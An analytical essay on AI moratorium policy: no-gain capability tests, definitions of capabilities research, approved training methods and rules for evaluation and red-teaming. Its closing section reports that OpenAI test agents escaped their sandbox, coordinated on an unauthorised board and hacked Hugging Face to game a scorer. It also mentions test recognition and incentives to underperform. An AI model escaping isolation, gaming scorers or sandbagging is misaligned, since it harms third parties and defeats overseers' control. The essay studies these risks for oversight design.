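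An index can also overstate what a gain means in practice. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and companies have focused their reinforcement learning. It cautions that the acceleration may not extend to other work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. A retrained model might therefore fail a no-gain test because it improved at skills that matter little outside the test. For a moratorium, this error is less serious than missing a real gain, but it could still delay a useful safety fix.

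### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, because it expresses capability as the length of task a model can complete. METR (2026) describes the calculation. Each model attempts about 230 tasks, most of them several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 1, a model would complete half of the 12-hour tasks and 80% of the 3-hour ones.

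Estimates for the best models are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. METR's measurements could barely confirm that Opus 4.6 was better, even though its estimated horizon had more than doubled, so they couldn't rule out a 20% gain in a retrained model. Cotra, who works at METR, did not doubt the improvement, partly because Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time.

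METR traces most of this uncertainty to the choice of tasks, since few are very long and none is over 30 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves also lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35%. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

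By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR then added harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at skills used in AI research, and that this progress is getting harder to measure. The report also covers work that a program can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Newer models have nevertheless moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Such grades can show a year of progress at the frontier, but probably not the effect of one retraining run.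 METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. This is a problem for a moratorium because research judgement is one of the abilities it most needs to track.

A no-gain test avoids some of these problems because it needs only the difference between two versions. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if every human time is too long by the same factor, both versions' horizons are too, and their ratio doesn't change. METR calculates each model's confidence interval separately, so a regulator would have to redo the calculation for both versions together to benefit from this.

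Even a ratio of time horizons can mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin of 20% would be stricter for some models than for others.

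A regulator would find it simpler to use METR's tasks without calculating time horizons, and compare how often each version of the model completes each task. This would also save money, because nobody would have to time human experts. Two timed attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

### Tests of dangerous skills

Drafters could also require tests of the skills they fear most. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes tests of a particular bottleneck, such as the laboratory skills a novice would need to make a biological weapon, from simulations of a larger part of an attack. Simulations are more realistic, but the Forum considers them too expensive to run on every model. A regulator might reserve them for major updates and use bottleneck tests for smaller ones.

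Some of the best evidence comes from trials with people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. Testers could compare a retrained model with a reference version in the same way. However, this was a pilot comparing two clearly different models, and ruling out a speed-up of a few per cent would require far more participants.

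Current judgements about successive models are also based on little evidence. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic. That may be enough to detect a large gain, but a no-gain rule depends on detecting small ones.

Safety retraining can hide a gain in a dangerous skill. Suppose the reference version answers every question on a biology test and gets 60% right. After retraining, the model refuses 10% of the questions but gets 66% of the others right. Its overall score is 0.9 × 66%, or 59.4%, which looks like a slight loss, but anyone who got around the refusals would have a model that is better at biology. To deal with this problem, some developers already keep copies with weaker safety restrictions for testing, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A test to show that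 retraining produced no gain would need such a copy of both the reference version and the retrained one.

### What safety training does to capability

Published evidence suggests that safety training usually has little effect on capability scores or lowers them slightly, so a no-gain rule would probably not block much of the work it is supposed to permit. In OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the model's average score on multiple-choice exams was 73.7% before human-feedback training and 74.0% after. That training aimed at helpfulness as well as safety, so the result may be weak evidence about refusal training alone.

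In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on safety examples, which made the models safer but lowered their scores on reasoning tests. In *STAR-1*, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on 1,000 examples, each of which worked through a safety policy before answering. Safety scores rose by an average of 40% on four benchmarks, while reasoning scores fell by an average of 1.1% across five tasks. The size of the loss seems to depend heavily on the training examples.

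None of these results would violate a 2-point margin. But the reasoning studies used separate safety datasets, whereas companies usually reward correctness, helpfulness and safety in the same training run. An update that combines the olympiad problems with the refusals could easily raise a model's score by more than 2 points. A no-gain test is most useful for these mixed updates.

A model's safety score can rise because the model has become more capable, so a higher score doesn't show that capability stayed the same. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for dozens of models and checked how closely safety benchmark scores correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, which means a developer could present an ordinary capability gain as progress in safety. The study compared different models rather than following one model through retraining, so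 it doesn't show that every attempt to raise such a safety score also raises capability. Still, a regulator should look at capability tests separately. A strict rule against capability gains may also forbid some real safety improvements, because a model that reasons better about whether a statement is true may be both more honest and more capable.

If a safety update lowers a model's mathematics score by 5 points, and the rules allow a 2-point margin above the original reference score, later training can raise the score by 7 points. Lowering the reference to the new score would remove the extra 5 points, but it would also penalise developers for safety updates and prevent them from repairing the side effects. Keeping the original reference is probably better, provided that testers check whether a different prompt brings back the lost ability.

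### Weak baselines, saturated tests and late results

A model's test score depends on the testers' skill and tools as well as the model's capability. Suppose testers get 60% from the reference version in 2027 and 68% from a retrained version in 2029, using better tools. The 8-point gain may come from the training, the tools or both. If the testers still have a working copy of the reference version, they can retest it with the 2029 tools. If it now scores 67%, the training added about a point.

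Even if testers put equal effort into both versions, the comparison may be unfair, because tools developed for one version may suit the other badly. METR tries out tools and prompts for each model on a small set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Testers could do this for both versions, also try each with the other's tools, and count each version's better result. They should also test several reasoning settings. In Jerry Kaplan's experiments, one model's harmful training hardly affected its answers while it reasoned step by step, but became obvious when he switched the reasoning off. Kaplan was measuring behaviour, but a capability gain could also appear in only one setting.

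Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists capability tests among 28 ways to check compliance but doubts they can settle whether someone has broken the rules. Scher thinks an unexplained gain can only prompt further investigation, because models increasingly recognise tests and nobody can reliably predict capability from the inputs to training. Comparing a model before and after retraining is easier than estimating everything it can do, because errors that affect both versions equally cancel out. But retraining may change how well the model recognises tests, and the resulting error would not cancel out. Developers normally want high scores, but under a moratorium they would benefit from a low score for the retrained model, so it matters who runs the tests.

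Saturated tests can also hide gains. If the reference version already scores 97%, the new version can gain at most 3 points, however much better it is. This problem should be easier to manage during a halt than it is today, because tests usually saturate when models improve. A test on which the reference version scores well below the maximum will stay useful for as long as the rule works, unless its questions leak. A developer could then train on the leaked questions or, to hide a gain, train the model to fail them. Testers can guard against this by using questions that no developer has seen. Whenever they add new questions, they have to run the reference version on them too.

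The most basic objection to relying on tests is that results arrive only after training, when the more capable weights already exist and someone could steal or secretly use them. That is a good reason to keep a limit on computation even under a rule against capability gains.

Developers can reduce the delay by testing saved copies of the model, or checkpoints, during training. The reinforcement learning run in the earlier example took 8 × 10^21 FLOP on a model with 100 billion active parameters. The developer could divide it into eight stages and test the model after each. If 5,000 answers average 2,000 tokens, one round of testing takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.2% of the compute for a stage. Long programming tasks take much more compute, and METR needs at least one to two weeks for a full evaluation, so the developer would have to leave both for the final version.

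The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are trying a similar approach, in which they evaluate one checkpoint thoroughly and then use automated measures to check that later changes stay within bounds. The Forum says these methods are not yet reliable. Until they are, developers can use checkpoint tests to decide when to stop a run that is clearly gaining capability, but they would still need to tightly restrict access to the finished model until the full comparison is complete.

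## Classifying work by its purpose and method

A ceiling on computation allows small training runs that improve capabilities, and a no-gain test detects an improvement only after training is over. A moratorium could also permit work according to its purpose, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, or according to the method a developer uses. Proposals for slowing AI development already include such definitions, because a company can't cut back its capability research without deciding which of its projects count as capability research.

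### What counts as a capabilities activity

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a standard definition of capabilities activities, the uses of computation that count as improving AI capability. A law or voluntary commitment could then limit how much computation goes into these activities. They exclude some uses from the total, including outside access to the models, "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development".

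In the ordinary sense of "narrow", training a model to refuse requests for nerve agents is narrow safety work, and adapting it to fill in a hospital's billing forms is narrow product work. Developing a better general method for training models to follow instructions is neither, even if a safety team does it.

Westover and Sheffield want the definition of capabilities activities to meet three requirements. A large cut in the computation spent on these activities should slow AI progress a lot. That should remain true when companies change or redescribe their work to escape the label. The definition should also be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how it classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how much the activity helps capability. For example, experts may argue for years about whether research into a model's internal workings leads to better models, but they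 can probably agree on whether a given project is such research.

A definition that counted everything an AI company does would meet all three requirements, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one. It lets companies spend their remaining computation on safety, and outside access spreads power and information about what the models can do. If the narrower definition is too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exclusion for narrow safety work, the one for narrow product work, or both.

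They would also rather count harmless work as capabilities than let real capability work escape. They put no number on this preference, but a simple calculation shows what it implies. Suppose that wrongly exempting a project does c times as much harm as wrongly counting one, and that p is the probability that the project advances capability. Exempting it has the lower expected harm only if

p × c < 1 − p, or p < 1 / (1 + c)

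With c at 9, a regulator should exempt only projects that have less than a 10% chance of advancing capability.

Over-counting does more harm under a halt than under the slowdown that Westover and Sheffield have in mind. Under a slowdown, a company can still carry out a wrongly counted safety fix by using part of its allowance for capabilities work. Under a halt it has no allowance, so the fault goes unfixed. Wrongly exempting a run also does more damage under a halt, so c could be higher or lower than under a slowdown, but a drafter shouldn't simply copy the slowdown value.

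Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little computation as negligible. That works for a limit on shares of computation but not for a halt. A company with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed performs about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP a week. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2.5% of that weekly total.

### Five activities from one week

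The table lists five things a developer might do in one week. The second column gives the likely result under Westover and Sheffield's definition, and the third gives the result if the regulator drops both narrow exclusions.

| Activity | With the narrow exclusions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| A model checks customers' conversations for misuse | Exempt | Exempt only as part of serving customers |
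| Fine-tuning on 200,000 example refusals | Exempt | Capabilities |
| Adapting a model to a hospital's billing forms | Exempt | Capabilities |
| A reinforcement learning update that rewards correct answers, helpfulness and refusals together | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Small experiments on a method that halves the attempts needed in reinforcement learning, using only refusals | Capabilities | Capabilities |

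Anthropic already does the first of these. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should look at it. With Claude Fable 5, the method catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The checks don't change weights, but Anthropic has used the results to improve its other classifiers, and a regulator would have to classify that training separately.

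The billing model is an easy case because skill at billing codes is unlikely to help anyone build better AI. A programming assistant for banks would be much harder to classify. The company could call it a product for one industry, but training it on bank software would probably improve its general programming ability, and programming is a large part of AI research.

A company would most want to dispute the last row, because its researchers would be using only safety data and might sincerely want better refusals. But the method might work equally well for mathematics, so the regulator has to classify what the researchers are trying to discover as well as the data they use.

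### Definitions based on effects and on risk

Larsen and Dean define capabilities work by its effects, counting any computation that increases capability, even if it also helps safety. Their central cases are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable AIs, and running models inside the company for any of these purposes. Larsen commented on a draft of Westover and Sheffield's definition, so it isn't surprising that the two proposals mostly agree.

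Taken literally, "any" positive effect would include fine-tuning a model to refuse requests if that also taught it a little chemistry. Larsen and Dean's category for other research is looser because it allows minimal side effects on capability, but someone then has to decide what counts as minimal. Larsen and Dean admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, and think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't use exempt internal computation in ways that greatly raise capability.

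The classification of an activity can change after it ends. Their example company spends 64% of its computation on capabilities research, but its capabilities total is 66% because another 2% goes into answering customers whose conversations it later uses for training. If the company answers a customer on Monday and adds the transcript to a training set on Friday, Monday's computation becomes capabilities work. When the company cuts its capabilities total to 20%, safeguard classifiers and other research each grow from 4% to 11% of its computation, which gives it much more room to mislabel work.

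The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would classify work by the severity of its risks. It suggests that the US government first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and computation into serving users and building applications, or into research that makes further automation safer. That research includes work outside the model, such as better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

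IFP leaves open which research the thresholds should cover, such as anything above a certain speed or only research into particular skills. It also accepts that capability might grow much faster than it does today. Its proposal therefore can't define permitted work under a moratorium, where the restrictions apply from the first day. IFP's attention to severity could still help decide borderline cases. For example, an update that might improve a model's virology skills deserves more suspicion than one that might improve its translation.

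### Controlled research and approved techniques

Scher and colleagues restrict research by category instead of counting shares of a company's computation. They divide restricted research into controlled research, which may continue under supervision, and prohibited research. Work on specific applications remains unrestricted. The restrictions also cover methods that would undermine verification without improving models. For example, a way to train one model across thousands of home computers might not make the model more capable, but it would let a developer avoid inspected sites.

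The MIRI draft agreement also restricts monitored training runs, which start at 10^22 FLOP, to methods on an approved list. An inspector can then compare the training program and data with an entry on the list, without asking why the company wants the training. If an entry permitted fine-tuning on example refusals, up to a stated number of FLOP, a company would qualify whether it wanted a safer model or good publicity. A company training on olympiad problems would not qualify under that entry, however good its reasons.

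For this to work, an entry has to name the data and the scoring as well as the algorithm. An entry that said only "reinforcement learning" would also permit the olympiad training. Detailed entries make the list longer and give companies more to argue about, but the arguments would be about files that an inspector can open.

An approved list can also block useful safety techniques invented after it was written. A list from 2016 would have left out training language models from human feedback, which later became a standard way to make them refuse harmful requests. Developers could still try new techniques in training runs too small to be monitored, but those runs would help least with the largest models, where a serious fault might matter most.

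The separate restrictions on research apply to small runs too. If a new way to teach refusals also made general training more efficient, the agreement could prohibit it in runs of any size. The technical body would need a way to remove techniques from the list and a quick way to add them, much as countries can amend the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A technique that looked harmless when the body approved it may become powerful once developers find better data for it.

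### Training from human feedback

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard it can be to classify a new technique. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems for goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a score. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better clip in each. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the system trained to get high scores from that model. With about 900 such choices, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip.

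Five years later, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They wanted a model that followed users' intentions and was truthful and less toxic. Human raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a similar method and released it in November 2022, and the commercial race that followed brought much more money into AI development.

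Training the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the run took about 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP. That is 1.6% of the pretraining compute and roughly half the monitoring threshold in the MIRI draft. It would take about 0.02% of a week's computation for the company with 100,000 H100s.

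Whether human feedback made GPT-3 more capable depends on the measure. Scores on several standard language tests fell at first, and Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses by mixing some pretraining into the feedback training. Much of the improvement came from drawing out abilities the model already had. Raters preferred the retrained model's answers to the original's 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when the original was given a carefully written prompt with examples. A no-gain test based on the standard tests might therefore have approved the update, even though it made the model far more useful to ordinary people.

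In his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano defended the research by arguing that simpler methods would have worked nearly as well, and that holding back would mainly have hidden what the models could do, making later progress more abrupt. This is a reasonable defence of a researcher whose competitors are free to do the same work, but a weaker reason to permit such research under a moratorium, which is supposed to stop the competitors as well.

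IFP describes a more recent case, a 2026 experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. Improving training algorithms requires the same skills of choosing hypotheses, running experiments and learning from the results. A company that retrained its models to do better at such safety problems could honestly describe the work as safety research and still end up with models that are better at AI research.

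### Whether anyone can judge purpose

A company's stated purpose is weak evidence under a moratorium, because every company has a reason to describe its work as safety research. Even a sincere statement doesn't settle how to classify the work, because companies usually train a model for capability and safety in the same run.

Developers couldn't easily avoid this by training for safety alone. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score for refusing dangerous ones, so developers also have to reward useful answers to harmless requests. Similarly, an AI agent could stay within its instructions by doing nothing, so its training also has to reward finishing the task, and those rewards may teach it to finish harder tasks.

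The two kinds of research may also overlap in ways that outsiders can't see. Tan (2026), in *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, suspects that AI companies have a store of alignment research that they can never publish because it is too close to their post-training secrets. This is speculation, but it would be a natural result of using one process for both.

A regulator can still examine things that usually go along with purpose, including the data, the scoring, the amount of computation, the tests researchers use to choose between versions, and what the company does with the results. If researchers say they are working on refusals but keep whichever version is best at programming, that choice is better evidence of their purpose than the project's title. The same approach works reasonably well for toxic chemicals.

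Before a moratorium begins, a regulator could test whether experts agree on these judgements. It could give several experts the same hundred project descriptions, taken from real companies, and count how often their labels match. It should allow for agreement by chance, because two reviewers who each label 90% of the projects as capabilities at random will agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agreement rate of 85% would therefore be poor evidence that the definition works. The hundred projects should include many mixed updates, because experts will all agree on clear cases such as the largest pretraining run.

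The regulator could run a second trial in which some descriptions come from people trying to disguise capability work. Westover and Sheffield's second requirement is about companies that do this, and experts who classify honest descriptions correctly may do much worse with dishonest ones.

### Committing to safety research before its side effects are known

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to study a regulator who does not yet know how safety research works but has to fix the shares of computation that an AI company uses for capability research, safety research and serving customers. The baseline assumes that these shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, that AI becomes better than the top human experts in 18 months, and that people lose control of it with a probability of 75%.

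The regulator wants to make that loss of control less likely, but it has promised to cap the service customers lose and to delay no capability by more than 12 months. With a cap of 11.5% on lost service, the best fixed division moves about ten percentage points of computation from customers to safety research, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to 58%.

Gan considers 13 versions of how safety research might work, which differ in how productive the research is and how well its results carry over to stronger models, among other things. The regulator must commit to a fixed division without knowing which version is true. In the ten versions where safety research has no side effects on capability, the probability of catastrophe under the division Gan's regulator chooses is at most 0.28 percentage points higher than under the best choice of a regulator who knew which version was true.

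The gap due to ignorance is much larger when safety research also advances capability. It rises to as much as 5.9 points under the same limit on lost service if customers can use the freed computation as soon as capability research ends. It is between 7.2 and 10.7 points when Gan varies other assumptions. Learning whether safety research advances capability would remove the 5.9-point gap, but learning whether the research is unproductive would not reduce it.

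The gap arises because, if safety research also improves capability, better models reach customers sooner and customers lose less service than the regulator expected. A regulator in Gan's model who had known this could have chosen more safety research. Under a moratorium, however, the improvement in capability would be a breach.

Gan's numbers don't apply to a halt, because the model describes a company whose capability keeps growing. It also assumes that classifying the side effect takes no resources and is perfectly accurate. Still, the model supports finding out which safety methods raise capability before setting a large allowance for them. A regulator could start with the methods that companies use most, such as human-feedback training, and measure each one's effect on capability in small models.

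### How wide a safety exemption should be

One argument for a broad exemption is that if a halt is to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, someone has to do the research that would make it safe. Companies now do little of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out how the company would report its use of computation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety took about 6% of the computation for AI research and development in one week. Larsen and Dean's example company has nearly the same proportion, 4 parts in 68.

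Gan's model also supports starting safety research early, because safety knowledge reduces every later danger. When the regulator in the model can vary the shares of computation over time, it puts more than a third of all computation into safety research at the start and less later. The probability of catastrophe is then 51%, compared with 58% under fixed shares, for the same loss of service.

The argument against any exemption is that companies will use it for capability research. Suppose a halt bans capability research but lets a company spend 25% of its computation on safety, the share the AI Futures Project suggested for a slowdown. If a fifth of this work advances capability as efficiently as ordinary research does, the company is still using 5% of its computation for capability, down from 64% in Larsen and Dean's example. If research labour stayed the same, software progress would continue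 at (5/64)^0.45, or about a third, of its earlier speed, according to the equation that Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt. The equation may not hold for such a large cut, but it illustrates how the first few per cent of computation can contribute more per unit than the rest.

A slowdown does not need an exemption, because companies can do their safety research within the capabilities allowance. Even Larsen and Dean's 15% cap leaves room for many refusal fine-tunes. A complete halt without an exemption would have blocked OpenAI's mental health update to GPT-5, and the simplicity of the definition does not justify that.

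The regulator could narrow a safety exemption by requiring companies to publish the exempt research, as the AI Futures Project does for the safety share in its slowdown. If Tan is right, companies would refuse to publish the research closest to their post-training methods, and that research would lose its exemption. However, publishing a safety method that also raises capability gives it to every other developer, so someone would have to review the work first.

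Much safety research needs no exemption from a training ban. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, look for ways past its safeguards and have it check conversations for misuse without changing its weights. The exemption could therefore be limited to retraining with listed methods, specified data and scoring, and a fixed amount of computation. Mixed updates would also have to pass the no-gain test, and research into better ways of training models would need separate permission, even for a safety team.

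## Rules for capability evaluation and red-teaming

A training ban can affect testing because eliciting a model's capabilities often means improving the model, or at least a copy of it. Testers give it better tools, more time and sometimes more training, as developers do when they improve a product.

Whether this elicitation counts as development depends on what happens after the test. If the testers record a score and restrict access to the improved copy, the deployed models are no more capable than before. If the company builds the testers' software into its product, or trains the next version on their records, the test has contributed to development even if nobody intended it. The rules therefore have to cover what a test produces as well as how testers run it.

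### The steps of a thorough evaluation

METR (2024) published guidelines for measuring what a model could do after moderate improvement, roughly what a clever user or someone who stole the weights might achieve. METR called the guidelines reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. The aim has still become common. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), seven of the twelve AI companies with published safety policies had committed to eliciting a model's full capability in tests.

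Suppose testers want to know how well a model can break into software. Under the guidelines, they would work roughly like this:

1. They build tasks. Each task needs a program with a known hole, a sealed-off computer to attack it from, and a scorer that checks whether the attack worked. Some tasks form a development set for practice, and the rest form a test set for the final result.
2. They remove refusals from a copy of the model. METR classes a refusal as a "spurious" failure, because a little fine-tuning would get rid of it. Anthropic calls such a copy "helpful-only".
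3. They add tools, including at least a command line and a way to keep track of long tasks.
4. They study the copy's failures on the development set and try to fix them. If it hands in answers without checking them, a reminder may be enough. If it misunderstands a technical concept, they make an honest attempt to train the weakness away.
5. They score the copy on the test set. They still correct spurious failures at this point, but real ones count against the model. An outsider can then read the transcripts, the records of everything the model wrote and did, to check that the testers sorted the failures correctly.

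METR also asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat their result. This is a good check on lazy testing, but under a moratorium it means officially approving a competition to improve the model.

### Products that could raise capability

| Product of the test | How it could raise capability |
|---|---|
| Task environments with automatic scorers | A company can use them for reinforcement learning, with the scorer supplying the reward |
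| Successful transcripts | A company can fine-tune a model on them |
| Improved agent software (the tools and instructions around the model) | Users get better results from the same weights |
| The fine-tuned copy | It is already more capable, and someone could release it, steal it or train other models on its outputs |

Training a model on test transcripts takes little compute. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks ten times each and succeeds half the time, and each successful transcript runs to a million tokens. The test would produce 500 million tokens of worked solutions, which the company would have generated and checked under the testing exemption. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on them would take 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.3% of the MIRI draft's ceiling for one retraining run.

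Improved agent software can go straight into a product. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), one AI model writes software to raise a weaker model's scores on four benchmarks. The model writing the software sees a random 2% of the questions and is graded mainly on the average score and partly on how few trial runs it needed. A company that replaced the benchmark questions with its customers' tasks would be doing ordinary product development without changing any model's weights.

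Red-teaming finds prompts that get past a model's safeguards. These prompts don't make the model more capable, but they give an attacker abilities that the developer had blocked. The developer needs examples of the attack to repair the fault, so a flat ban on training with test records would have obstructed repairs like the improved classifier for Claude Fable 5.

### How much elicitation adds

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven difficult benchmarks. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They raised the typical token limit 78-fold on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions (from 64,000 to 5 million tokens), 625-fold on a medical benchmark, and tenfold on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The models could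 also summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and submit an answer up to 999 times.

Scores rose substantially on cybersecurity, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of command-line work, but less on some other benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues did no fine-tuning and wrote no benchmark-specific software, so they regard their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve. In one version, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. This feedback is realistic for an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked, but not for someone who can't check the answers.

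Newer models made better use of the large token budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget increasingly understates what they can do. In the no-gain test, testers should therefore compare the retrained model with the reference version at several budgets, because the two might score the same with 64,000 tokens while the retrained model does clearly better with 5 million.

### The review article in the MIRI draft

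Article XIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the treaty's technical body require tests of models that developers make through declared training or post-training. The body's own officials carry out the tests, at its facilities or at monitored computing sites. The results would help the body decide whether to change the limits on training, the size of clusters that need monitoring, the checks on chips or the list of restricted research. Scher and colleagues suggest that reviewers also look for unexpected behaviour and read the training data for signs that a developer is teaching a model a specific dangerous skill, such as automating AI research.

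Governments may learn which tests took place and receive a summary of the results. They get no access to a model they didn't train unless its owner agrees. The head of the technical body may release details to governments or the public if that seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

However, another article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Together, the two articles would give most members a summary and those two countries the full results, perhaps including transcripts and agent software. The United States and China are also the countries best able to reuse this material. The drafters could exempt it from the duty to share, but each of the two powers would then have to trust tests that it couldn't check.

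Scher and colleagues want the technical body to track elicitation because someone could discover a prompting method that makes an old model much better at a critical task. The method would work on every copy of the model, including those people have already downloaded, and inspectors of training runs would not detect it. If it worked on most models, a training limit that had seemed safe would be too high.

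The article's wording doesn't quite serve this aim because it covers models made through declared training. Read literally, that excludes models that predate the agreement and have not been retrained since. Those models can improve only through better prompts and tools, so the article should cover any model in use.

Testers may also break the agreement by accident. The draft's research restrictions cover better inference algorithms, and a tester looking for a model's best performance could easily discover one. The draft also requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries. This would help testers, who would probably be among its most frequent users.

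### Who tests models now

Current testers depend on access that companies grant. AISI tests models on its own research systems, and developers let it switch off the filters that normally block misuse. Anthropic also gave AISI an unreleased version of Claude Mythos. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access to models and computing power.

Companies also influence what independent evaluators can publish. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set the scope, could remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

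A treaty body with the power to require tests would depend less on companies' goodwill. But it would still need their help to test well, because a developer usually knows best which tools and settings suit its model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws in software. In the benchmark it used, ExploitGym, an agent has to attack a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with weaker safeguards than public models because the test was meant to measure what they could do. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on this test. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own.

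METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers.

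Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the hidden data. OpenAI's version contained no such check, so much of the attack was unnecessary even for cheating.

OpenAI then separated its test environments more strictly and reduced their internet access. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the internal model most responsible, paused some training, and began rewarding models for stopping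 when a task is broken. That last measure is safety retraining, which a moratorium would have to permit separately from the test that revealed the need for it.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope OpenAI had agreed to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

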